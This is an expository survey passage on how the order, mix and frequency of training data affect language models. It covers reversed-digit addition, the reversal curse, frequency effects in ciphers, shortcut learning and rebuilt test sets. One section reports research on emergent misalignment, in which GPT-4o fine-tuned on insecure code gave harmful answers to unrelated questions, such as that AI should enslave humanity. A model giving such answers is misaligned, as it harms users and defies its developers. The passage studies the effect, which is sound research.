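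A small experiment in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also suggests that curated data helps only if the learning rate is still high enough. The team raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training. This helped when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then fell, and that run had the best benchmark score of the four, 38.10. With a cosine schedule, the same data made the score slightly worse. Both schedules lowered the rate from a peak of 0.001 to 0.0001, but the cosine schedule had already reached about 0.00012 when the share of curated data rose. The team suspects that this rate was too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture, but it compared only four runs and plans further tests.

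These results all support choosing the data order and the learning-rate schedule together, as *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) recommends.

### Oldest first

Putting text in date order also relies on the stronger influence of recently seen examples, but the aim is to keep the model's facts up to date. The age of the data matters even for models trained in the usual way. *Pretrainer’s Guide to Training Data*, a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, found that performance dropped when the test data and the pretraining data came from different times, and that fine-tuning did not make up for it.

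In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6 billion weights in date order on snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared them with models trained on shuffled text. They wrote more than 7,000 questions tied to particular times to test whether a model connects a fact with the right period.

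The models trained in date order matched the shuffled ones on general language understanding and common knowledge. Their knowledge of facts that change was more recent and more precise about dates, while the shuffled models tended towards older information. Pilchen and colleagues suggest the shuffled models may do this because older facts appear more often in the data. Hossain and colleagues considered the same explanation for their models' outdated answers.

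This is the closest evidence so far that order can decide which of two conflicting facts a model gives, although sorting by date reorders all the other text too. Snapshots are dated by when the crawler collected the pages, so recent ones contain many pages written years earlier. Outdated statements therefore keep reappearing, which probably weakens the effect of date order.

Training in date order has the same problem that Luo and colleagues found with putting the best data last. If the learning rate falls close to zero by the end, the newest snapshot has little effect on the model, although it contains the facts the method is meant to favour. A developer who adds a new snapshot every few months would have to raise the rate again each time or never lower it fully.

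Some researchers use date order to keep later information out of a model. A test of whether a model could have predicted an event in 2005 is worthless if the model has already read about the event. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) therefore starts with models trained only on text up to December 1999 and continues training them on later text, saving versions for successive points in time. Scores on two language benchmarks generally rose as training went on, and nearly all the models beat the older BERT and GPT-2. The rise can't be attributed to the date order, because the later models had seen more text as well as newer text, and from 2013 the data also included high-quality web pages.

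## The order of items inside a training example

Shuffling examples leaves each one unchanged. Rearranging the words within an example has a more direct effect, because it changes which predictions the model practises. Most language models read from left to right and give a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the probability

p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training on a text raises the probability the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. The text "A B" therefore trains the model to predict B from A, and "B A" trains it to predict A from B. Probability theory connects the two, since p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B). But nothing in training makes the network carry out this calculation, so it can be good at one prediction and very bad at the other.

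### Addition with reversed digits

If you write the answer to 47 + 85 from left to right, as 132, you have to start with the leading digit, which can depend on every digit of both numbers (47 + 52 is 99, but 48 + 52 is 100). If you write it backwards, as 231, you can use the method that schools teach. You add 7 and 5, write 2 and carry 1, then add 4, 8 and the carried 1, write 3, and finally write the last carry.

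The model can work out each carry from the previous column, even though the reversed answer doesn't contain the carries. Two digits that add up to 10 or more always produce a carry, and two that add up to 8 or less never do. If they add up to 9, there is a carry only if the digit just written is 0.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, compared plain and reversed answers by training a transformer with 10.6 million weights from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits. It got 87.18% of new sums right with plain answers and 99.97% with reversed ones. Plain accuracy levelled off slightly above 85% even with 10,000 training sums, while reversed accuracy rose sharply between 1,000 and 4,000. Part of the gap may come from a marker symbol the team put at both ends of the reversed sums but not the plain ones, since similar padding had helped with both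 formats.

Writing out the carries as well cut the number of training sums needed for perfect accuracy to 2,000, and spelling out every step cut it to 1,000, though it made each example much longer. The reversed format did worse than the plain one under at least one distribution shift. When no training number had a 5 in the units column, the reversed model got 66% of the sums with a 5 there right, compared with 76.7% for the plain model.

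*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests another possible reason why plain answers are hard to learn from. During training, the model sees the correct earlier digits when it predicts each digit, and the leading digits contain information about the rest. A model that relies on this information may never learn to add properly.

Reversing the digits doesn't always help, though. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a transformer of the same size to add four numbers below 1,000, and it learned faster with plain answers. In both formats it learned the digits in order from the leading digit down to the units. Zhao and colleagues attribute this order to correlations in the data. A large leading digit in one of the four numbers makes a large sum more likely, but no single input digit is correlated with the units digit of the answer. The model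 seems to fit the easy correlation first and build on it. When the team replaced the thousands digit of the reversed answers with a random digit, the model failed to learn the lower digits, even though it writes those first.

The number of cases in each column may explain part of the disagreement. For a sum of two numbers, each digit of the reversed answer depends on two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 cases. For a sum of four numbers, it depends on four digits and a carry from 0 to 3, which makes 40,000 cases. The reversed format reduces how much of the text each digit depends on, but the model still has to learn the rule. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as the amount of training data.

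### Solutions and premises

In a Sudoku puzzle, some empty cells follow directly from the given numbers, and others become solvable only once those are filled. A training text that lists the solution row by row might make a model start with one of the hardest cells. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) instead used the order in which a solver program had filled the cells, which greatly improved the model's performance. With beam search, which keeps several partial solutions open at once, the model did about as well on 18,000 test puzzles as a neural network hand-designed for Sudoku.

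The order of the premises in a problem can also affect a model's answer. Suppose a puzzle states "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if C then D", and asks whether D follows from A. A reader can reach the answer in one pass through these premises, but has to go back and forth if they are in another order. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024), models did best when the premises came in the order of the proof, and their performance fell by more than 30% on problems that required reading back and forth. Models showed the same kind of effect on mathematical word problems.

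The training data may be the cause, because people usually write premises in the order they use them. The paper lists the mixture of training data as one possible cause, along with the left-to-right design and the training objective, but leaves the explanation to future work. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same proofs, one with the premises in order and one with them shuffled. The drop of over 30% was also measured on models from early 2024. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer and could start by putting the premises in order, which would probably reduce the effect.

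### The reversal curse

The order in which a sentence states a fact can determine whether a model can answer a question about it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases.

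| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The figure for descriptions is lower partly because descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly than names. When the name came before the description in the training examples and the model then had to name the person described, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the data, so it had not learned the reverse fact even weakly. Changing the model size, using a larger data set and adding other facts that appeared in both orders made no difference. However, models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

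Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name the child of each of these parents, GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. That 33% is a share of only the pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

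More recent models still do worse on reverse questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They call a question direct if its answer comes later in the source text than the thing it asks about, and reverse if the answer comes earlier. Given the original text up to the answer, the strongest models, including GPT-5, could supply 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they found reverse questions harder than direct ones, and they failed to recall 25 to 33% of the facts, with a fact counted as recalled only if the model answered both kinds of question correctly. A correct answer to a reverse question doesn't show that a model can reverse what it learns, because many facts appear on the web in both orders.

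When the questions were multiple-choice, the models had no more trouble with reverse questions than with direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reverse facts are present in the weights but hard to recall. However, a multiple-choice question supplies the candidates, so the model can check each one in the direction it saw in training. If the question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and one option is Oasis, the model only needs to recall where Oasis first played. Reasoning before answering also helped, especially with rare facts and reverse questions. It could work in the same way if the model generates candidates and checks them.

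### Why the reverse fact is missing

The direction of training explains why a step on "A is B" doesn't directly teach the model to produce A from B, but not why models fail to learn the general rule that one implies the other, since they see many facts in both orders. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that an ordinary transformer can learn the rule if each person or thing is a single symbol instead of a name made of several tokens. They trained the models on both directions for one group of entities and only one direction for another, then tested them on the missing directions. The models scored a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98. This is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so it is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

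Wang and Sun suggest two reasons why names cause trouble. First, the network represents a person in one place when it reads the name and in another when it predicts the name, and it may not connect the two. Second, people with similar names get in each other's way during training. Suppose that a and b are the network's internal representations of two people, and that α and β are the patterns of activity that their names produce in the layer below. A gradient step on the loss L with learning rate η then changes a by

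−η‖α‖² × ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) × ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change in a that would lower the loss. The second is the part of the change for b that carries over to a, and it grows with the overlap between the two patterns. In experiments with a redesigned model that predicts representations instead of names, performance fell steadily as more entities shared a first or last name.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a model answered reverse questions more accurately when names were shorter, as expected if names are the problem. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on invented couples, using statements such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob". After training on these statements alone, the model could not name Bob's wife. When they added statements that seem to contain no information,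 such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", accuracy on the reverse questions rose from near zero to about 50%. It was nearly 100% with one-token names and 10% with three-token names.

The trick seems to work because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" are paired with the same name in training, so the model can transfer the wife of one to the other. But the trick is fragile. The simpler statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help, and the result depended heavily on the strength of weight decay. The models also tended to learn the shortcut of copying the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

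### Training in more than one direction

A more direct remedy is to train the model on the missing prediction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used every text twice, once forwards and once with its words in reverse order but names left intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than models given standard training with the same amount of computation.

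Other methods hide some of the tokens and train the model to restore them from the text on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which has this kind of training objective, compared with 0% for Llama. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out that masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in hidden tokens step by step, are trained to predict tokens in a vast number of orders, including left to right.

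In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined which hidden tokens matter. They compared BERT-style training, in which the model sees both sides of a gap, with a method for left-to-right models that puts a gapped copy of the sentence before the full sentence. Most facts appeared in both directions in training, but the test facts appeared only as "A is B".

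| Data set | BERT-style | Copy with gaps first | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models could answer reverse questions only if training had sometimes made them predict A from the rest of the sentence. The methods in the last two rows used very different pretrained models, so the table doesn't show which method is better. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the networks' activations and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Using a simple classifier, they found no consistent step from one to the other. The models seem to store the two as separate facts, although this test can't rule out a more complicated connection.

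Hiding A still doesn't fully explain the success. From "___ is B", a model practises finding A when B is to the right of the gap, but in the question "B is ___" it is to the left. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain the transfer in a model with one layer. The support that token B gives to the answer A is

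attention paid to B × strength of the link from B to A

Training a model to fill in A in "___ is B" strengthens the link from B to A. Only the attention depends on the positions of the tokens, so the reverse question, "B is ___", can use the same link as long as the model attends enough to B. Left-to-right training on "A is B" instead strengthens the link from A to B, which doesn't help with the reverse question.

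This account of a shared link applies to networks in which position affects only attention. BERT adds position information to the tokens themselves, so Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence of separate storage does not necessarily contradict the account. The proof that attention carries over also rests on a statistical assumption that Jeon and colleagues have not shown to hold for practical models.

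Diffusion models still have this problem to some extent. *DiffER* (2026) reports that one model's performance collapsed on direct reversal questions. The paper attributes this to the model handling the tokens of a name separately, and to training data that are skewed towards one direction and contain too few relations. If training hides only half of a name, the model can fill it in from the other half without learning anything from the description, which may be why part of the proposed remedy is to hide whole names. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about editing facts in a trained model, where an edit can change the answer to a question in one direction but not in the other.

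### What shares a context window

Order within an example also depends on how developers cut up their text. A model can process only a fixed number of tokens at a time, called its context window, and documents rarely fit it exactly. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of equal length. A piece can then begin in the middle of a recipe and end with the start of a court ruling, so the model is trained to predict the ruling from the recipe. Developers can instead use padding, which means giving each document its own window and filling the remaining space with empty tokens. A 600-token document would waste 40% of a 1,000-token window.

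In *Optimizing Packing and Shuffling Strategies for Enhanced Performance in Generative Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that padding gave lower perplexity by the end of training but was less efficient. They also varied the size of the shuffled blocks. When the average document was longer than the window, which they call the most common case, perplexity was lowest with blocks the same length as the window. This makes sense because smaller blocks would fill a window with unrelated fragments, while larger ones would keep several windows from one document next to each other, reducing the benefit of shuffling.

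A developer could also put related documents in the same window, so that the first helps predict the second. This should give the model more practice at using earlier text. But if the documents are near-copies, like ten versions of one agency report, much of that practice would be in copying.

### Models trained on shuffled words

Several studies found that models trained on sentences with their words in random order did almost as well on GLUE, a widely used set of tests of language understanding, as models trained on normal sentences. One could conclude that word order matters little and that models get most of the information they need from which words occur together.

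Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It*, found that some earlier work had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, which left some of the original token order intact. If a tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", these pieces stay together and in order wherever the word lands, so the model can still learn that nearby positions belong together.

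Even models trained on text that was shuffled after being split into tokens retained some information about order. Abdou and colleagues attribute this to a statistical link between a sentence's length and the frequencies of its words. A token in position 40 must come from a long sentence, so its position alone makes some words more likely than others.

The good results also depended on the choice of tests. Abdou and colleagues found that various tasks outside GLUE require word order, and that fine-tuning often couldn't make up for training a model on shuffled text.

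## How the mix of training data shows in behaviour

Even in well-shuffled data, some phrases and tasks occur far more often than others. A model is therefore trained more on the common ones, which can affect its answers even when a simple rule determines the correct answer. The data also contains accidental regularities, and a model may learn these instead of the pattern its developers intended. In fine-tuning, the examples may all be of one kind, and training on them can change the model's answers even on subjects the examples never mention.

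### Adjectives in their usual order

English speakers say "large wooden box" rather than "wooden large box", though few could state the rule. In *Black Big Boxes*, Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) examined whether language models learn this rule or only repeat the word pairs they have seen most often. They used the Pythia models because the training data, the Pile, is publicly searchable.

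The team collected 2,678 phrases with two adjectives and a noun from books, Wikipedia, transcribed speech and other sources, then swapped the adjectives in each. They measured a model's preference as

preference = log P(original order) − log P(swapped order)

and counted it as correct if it was above zero. Replacing the probabilities with counts from the Pile shows how well one could do by always choosing the more common order. The table compares this with some rules from linguistics and with the largest model.

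| Basis for choosing the order | Correct |
|---|---|
| Shorter adjective first | 49.6% |
| Adjective that occurs more typically with the noun goes next to it | 62.4% |
| More subjective adjective first (1,005 phrases with ratings) | 69.3% |
| More common order of the two adjectives in the Pile | 90.3% |
| Pythia with 12 billion weights, phrase alone | 91.6% |
| The same model, phrase in its sentence | 94.1% |

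These figures come from the first version of the paper. A later version gives 86.8%, 88.1% and 91.7% for the last three rows. In both versions, the counts score only 1.3 points lower than the model does without the sentence.

This doesn't prove that the model relies on the counts. Because people wrote the text in the Pile, the counts reflect their preference for orders like "large wooden". A model that had learned an abstract rule would therefore match the counts too. Pairs that the model has never seen are a better test, but only four of the 2,678 were missing from the Pile. Jumelet and colleagues instead went through the first tenth of the training data batch by batch and tested saved checkpoints on pairs that had not yet appeared in either order. Models with 70 million and 1.4 billion weights both reached about 85% accuracy on these pairs.

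Counts of the pair can't explain that result, so the models must have inferred a pattern from other phrases. The pattern could still be fairly simple, such as a tendency for "large" to come early and "wooden" to stand next to the noun. The test also left out pairs the model had already seen in the swapped order, which probably removed many of the difficult ones. The 85% is a high point, and accuracy fell as training went on and fewer unseen pairs remained. By the end only about 35 were left, which gives a standard error of around 6 points, and they were probably unusual.

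The first version of the paper called this generalisation limited. The later version calls it robust in the abstract but still limited in the discussion. As a more decisive test, Jumelet and colleagues propose removing every sentence with a double adjective from the training data and seeing whether a new model still learns adjective order.

Frequency also matters for word combinations such as "pick up". *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) found effects of phrase frequency in all four models in one experiment, including one with 7 billion weights. These effects were stronger in later layers. The effects of a phrase's predictability were less consistent and differed in direction between models.

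### Common and rare tasks

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that added an artificial task to the training data and compared runs that differed only in how often it appeared. This isolates the effect of frequency, which counting phrases in existing data can't do because common phrases also differ from rare ones in other ways. The models learned tasks in order of frequency, and larger models learned rare tasks much better than smaller ones did. The larger models also did well on new examples of the tasks, so they had not just memorised the training examples.

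The researchers then kept the overall frequency fixed and varied the spacing by adding N examples of the task every N batches, with N between 1 and 100. Models with longer gaps had a higher loss on the task, which suggests that they forgot part of it between appearances. But if all N examples went into one batch, these models also took fewer gradient steps on the task, which could explain some of the difference. Either way, how well a model learns a task depends on more than the number of examples.

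In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that frequency in the training data would affect language models' accuracy even on tasks with a single correct answer and a simple method for finding it. One of their tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of two, and people often use it to hide spoilers in online forums. The two shifts are equally simple to decode, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much more accurate with a shift of 13.

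The probability of the text itself also mattered. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make the text even less likely. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task and comparison | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin, common or rare variant | 42% | 23% |
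| Decoding a shift of 13, likely or unlikely answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words, likely or unlikely answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13, likely or unlikely input | 21% | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of unlikely answers with Bayes' rule. Choosing the most probable output for an input is the same as choosing the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

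Only one output fits the input to a cipher, so the first factor would determine the output of a model that had learned the cipher perfectly. A model that has learned it imperfectly also gives some wrong outputs a first factor above zero, and the second factor can then make one of them more probable than the correct output. For example, if the first factor is 9 times as high for the correct word as for a wrong one, but the wrong word is 20 times as likely in ordinary text, the wrong word is about twice as probable overall. If the model knew the cipher better and the first factor were 99 times as high for the correct word, the correct word would be about 5 times as probable.

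GPT-4's wrong answers are often fluent English. With a shift of 12, for example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's task can be written as a product of these two factors, not that the model multiplies them.

### Retests and their limits

A 2024 journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and found the same kinds of effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) then tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, but the gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared.

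Part of the reason may be that the tests had become too easy. When the team made them harder, the gap returned. o1-preview sorted lists much better in alphabetical order than in reverse when every word began with the letter i. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did worse on the rarer shift of 12 when the answer was less likely. The calculation with Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, because a slightly weaker grasp of the cipher matters only when the correct answer is unlikely compared with the alternatives.

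A model can also reach similar accuracy on two tasks while using different amounts of reasoning. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens when working with second letters.

All these tests link behaviour to training data only indirectly, because OpenAI hasn't published the data for GPT-4 or o1 and the task frequencies are estimates from internet text in general. The most likely sentences came from a news site and may themselves have been in the training data, which would make them easier to produce. Shuffled sentences would probably cause people trouble too. Models have improved a great deal since o1-preview came out in September 2024, so the gaps may now be smaller. A model that writes and runs a short decoding program avoids the problem almost entirely, and McCoy and colleagues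 suggest such a tool as one remedy.

### Cues that happen to work

Frequency can also cause problems when two things usually occur together in the training data. A model meant to recognise one of them can score well by recognising the other, which is called shortcut learning.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of land birds, and 95% of each kind show the bird in its usual surroundings. One rule for telling the two kinds apart uses only the background, and another uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time.

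| Photographs | Number | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 4,750 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 250 | 0% | 90% |
| Land birds on land | 4,750 | 100% | 90% |
| Land birds on water | 250 | 0% | 90% |
| All | 10,000 | 95% | 90% |
| All, with backgrounds swapped | 10,000 | 5% | 90% |

A developer who picked the rule with the higher score on a random held-out set would choose the background rule. This rule is an extreme case of overfitting to the distribution, like using byline layout to identify sports reports in the earlier example. It scores 95% overall, even though it misclassifies every bird in two groups.

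Combining both cues doesn't necessarily help a network. If the cues are independent for each kind of bird, the best way to combine them is to add their log odds. The background contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, in favour of the answer it suggests, and the bird contributes ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. Because the background's contribution is larger, the best possible classifier with these two cues gives the same answers as the background rule. If only 80% of the photographs had the usual background, its contribution would fall to 1.39, and the best classifier would go by the bird whenever the cues disagreed.

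The shortcut is therefore the right solution for the data the developer supplied, and the proportions alone can determine whether a model uses it. Real photographs of birds contain more than a single yes-or-no cue, so a clear picture of a duck might outweigh a forest behind it. A network may also learn a background first because it is easier to detect, even when the bird is the more reliable cue. Similarly, the transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained to add four numbers first fitted an easy correlation with the leading digit. The sites in Zhou and colleagues' collections of unreliable news were the same kind of shortcut in real data.

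### Changing what the shortcut is worth

One remedy is to balance the groups. The developer could keep only 250 photographs from each, which makes the background useless as a cue but discards 90% of the data. Counting each photograph with an unusual background 19 times in the loss gives the same proportions without discarding any data. Another method concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

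Weighting can fail in a large network, though. With the usual loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, an example's pull on the model's score for that answer is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the network uses the background for most photographs and memorises the 500 exceptions, so that p reaches 0.999 for each exception. Even with a weight of 19, an exception then has a pull of only 0.019, less than a fifth of the 0.1 from an ordinary photograph with p = 0.9. The network can fit all its training examples and still rely on the background in new photographs. Early stopping or stronger weight decay can help by preventing the network from memorising the exceptions.

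Another option, which takes less compute, is to retrain only the last layer on a small balanced set. This can work if the earlier layers already distinguish the birds and the last layer gives that information too little weight, but it can't make up for a distinction that the earlier layers never learned.

All these methods require someone to notice the shortcut and label the backgrounds of at least some photographs. They can also lower average accuracy. In the table, switching from the background rule to the bird rule raises accuracy from 0% to 90% in the two worst groups but lowers the average from 95% to 90%. Whether that is an improvement depends on which photographs the model will be used on and how much each kind of mistake matters.

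### Insecure code and unrelated questions

A model can also learn something much broader than its examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned on code with security flaws started giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving in ways that conflict with what a model's developers and users want.

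Their study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned version gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Its answers to a request for philosophical thoughts included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. It sometimes answered other questions with harmful or violent advice.

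The 20% applies only to the selected questions, so it is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. Even on those questions, most answers were not misaligned. The effect also varied between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll likewise says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* that broad misalignment occurs "in some cases".

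Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, and neither produced the effect. The first, fine-tuning on secure code, indicates that the effect isn't a general result of training on code. The second used insecure code framed as educational, which indicates that the flaws alone are not enough. The effect seems to depend on what the flaws mean in context, since hiding a security hole in someone's software is harmful but writing one on request for a lesson is helpful.

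However, a control can miss a rare effect. If a model gave misaligned answers 1% of the time, a test of 100 answers would contain none about 37% of the time. The controls are therefore better evidence that the data sets have very different effects than that the harmless ones are completely safe.

### Why the effect might spread

The fine-tuning data don't determine how widely the new behaviour should apply. If every training example is a request for code, a model can fit the data equally well by learning to write insecure code when asked for code or by learning to act against the user's interests in general. To a first-order approximation, a gradient step on insecure code also makes a harmful answer to another question more likely if the gradients for the two point in similar directions. They might if pretraining on text by many kinds of authors has led the network to represent different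 kinds of harmful behaviour in overlapping ways.

One can also think of the model as inferring what kind of author would write the examples. Suppose the odds that it is imitating a malicious author rather than a helpful one start at 1 to 1,000. If a malicious author hides a security flaw in half of all programs and a helpful one leaves one by accident in 5%, each insecure example multiplies the odds by ten. After six examples, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the malicious author. Secure examples lower the odds, while insecure examples leave them unchanged if the user asked for the flaw for a lesson, because both authors would then include it.

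This reasoning fits both controls, but gradient descent does not calculate this way. The change was also far less complete than the reasoning predicts, since even the selected questions got misaligned answers only a fifth of the time. The reasoning is closest to a suggestion by Betley and colleagues, as reported in Nature Asia's English summary, that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour. According to the summary, how the behaviour spreads "remains unclear".

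*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding safety alignment. On this view, training on insecure code undoes part of the earlier training that taught the model to avoid harmful answers. Ordinary catastrophic forgetting can't be the full explanation, because training on secure code should then have caused misalignment too. The gradients from insecure code would have to work specifically against the earlier safety training. Testing a pretrained model that has no safety training to erode would help separate the explanations.

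The broad change may also be easier to learn, because a narrow one requires the network to represent both the harmful behaviour and the condition that limits it to code. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that researchers found a lower loss for the broad solution than for the narrow one. This account is second-hand, so the idea still needs testing.

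### Chat format as a cue

The chat format usually has the opposite effect, because it ties a behaviour to a particular context. A pretrained model given only the question "What is the capital of Australia?" may continue with more questions, since many web pages contain quizzes. To turn it into a chatbot, developers fine-tune it on conversations in which one marker opens the user's turn and another opens the reply. These markers hardly ever occur in other text, so they are an almost perfect cue that an answer should follow.

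If a direct answer follows half of the questions in ordinary web text and 99% of those in the marked conversations, the log odds of an answer, as used in the bird example, are 0 in the web text and about 4.6 in the conversations. Fine-tuning can teach the model this difference without removing its ability to continue a quiz, so the model may go back to continuing the text if someone leaves out the markers.

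The experiments on adjectives show, on a small scale, how context can select a behaviour without changing the model's weights. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights slightly preferred "red small houses" after a sentence about someone's favourite colour of houses, but preferred "small red houses" after the same sentence about size. Jumelet and colleagues chose these two examples for illustration. Over the whole collection, the true context strengthened the preference for the original order in 65.1% of cases, compared with 39.6% for random contexts.

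Pretraining data show what follows a question without chat markers, and fine-tuning data show what follows a question with them. Fine-tuning only on insecure code provides no such contrast between requests for code and other requests, so nothing in the loss confines the harmful behaviour to code.

Adding ordinary questions with good answers to the fine-tuning data should narrow the effect. But the model might then learn to behave well on questions that look like the added ones and still behave badly on others, such as questions laid out like programming tasks. A test of only ordinary questions would miss this, so testers would have to vary the format of the questions as well as their subject.

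## Scores on rebuilt and altered test sets

Overfitting to the training distribution doesn't show on a held-out test set from the same source, so researchers need new items that require the same skill to detect it. They can rebuild the test set by repeating the procedure that produced it, or alter the existing items in ways that shouldn't matter, such as by changing the names and numbers in a word problem. A model that scores lower on the new items may have overfitted, but the old items may also have leaked into its training data, or the new ones may be harder.

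### The original recipe, repeated

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after researchers had competed on both for almost ten years. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that the original pictures came from, and two graduate students labeled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 pictures that had been uploaded to the photo site Flickr at about the same time as the originals. They paid online workers to check the pictures, as the original team had done.

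Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The first report on the CIFAR-10 experiment, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, gave drops of 4 to 10 points for deep networks. Recht and colleagues compare the drop on ImageNet to about five years of progress in the field.

However, the order of the models hardly changed, and recent models' lead over older ones grew on the new pictures. On CIFAR-10, the best model was 5.4 points ahead of an older network called VGG on the original test set and 10.6 points ahead on the rebuilt one. This is evidence against the adaptivity gap, because recent models come from a longer history of tuning on the original test pictures. If that tuning had mainly fitted them to those pictures, their lead should have shrunk on new ones.

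Part of that growth comes from measuring in percentage points. A model that gets 98% of pictures right has few borderline cases, so a slightly harder test costs it fewer points than it costs a model at 85%. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill s. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

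accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's z falls by the same amount. The last column of the table shows the fall in z, calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Original test set | Rebuilt test set | Drop in points | Fall in z |
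|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
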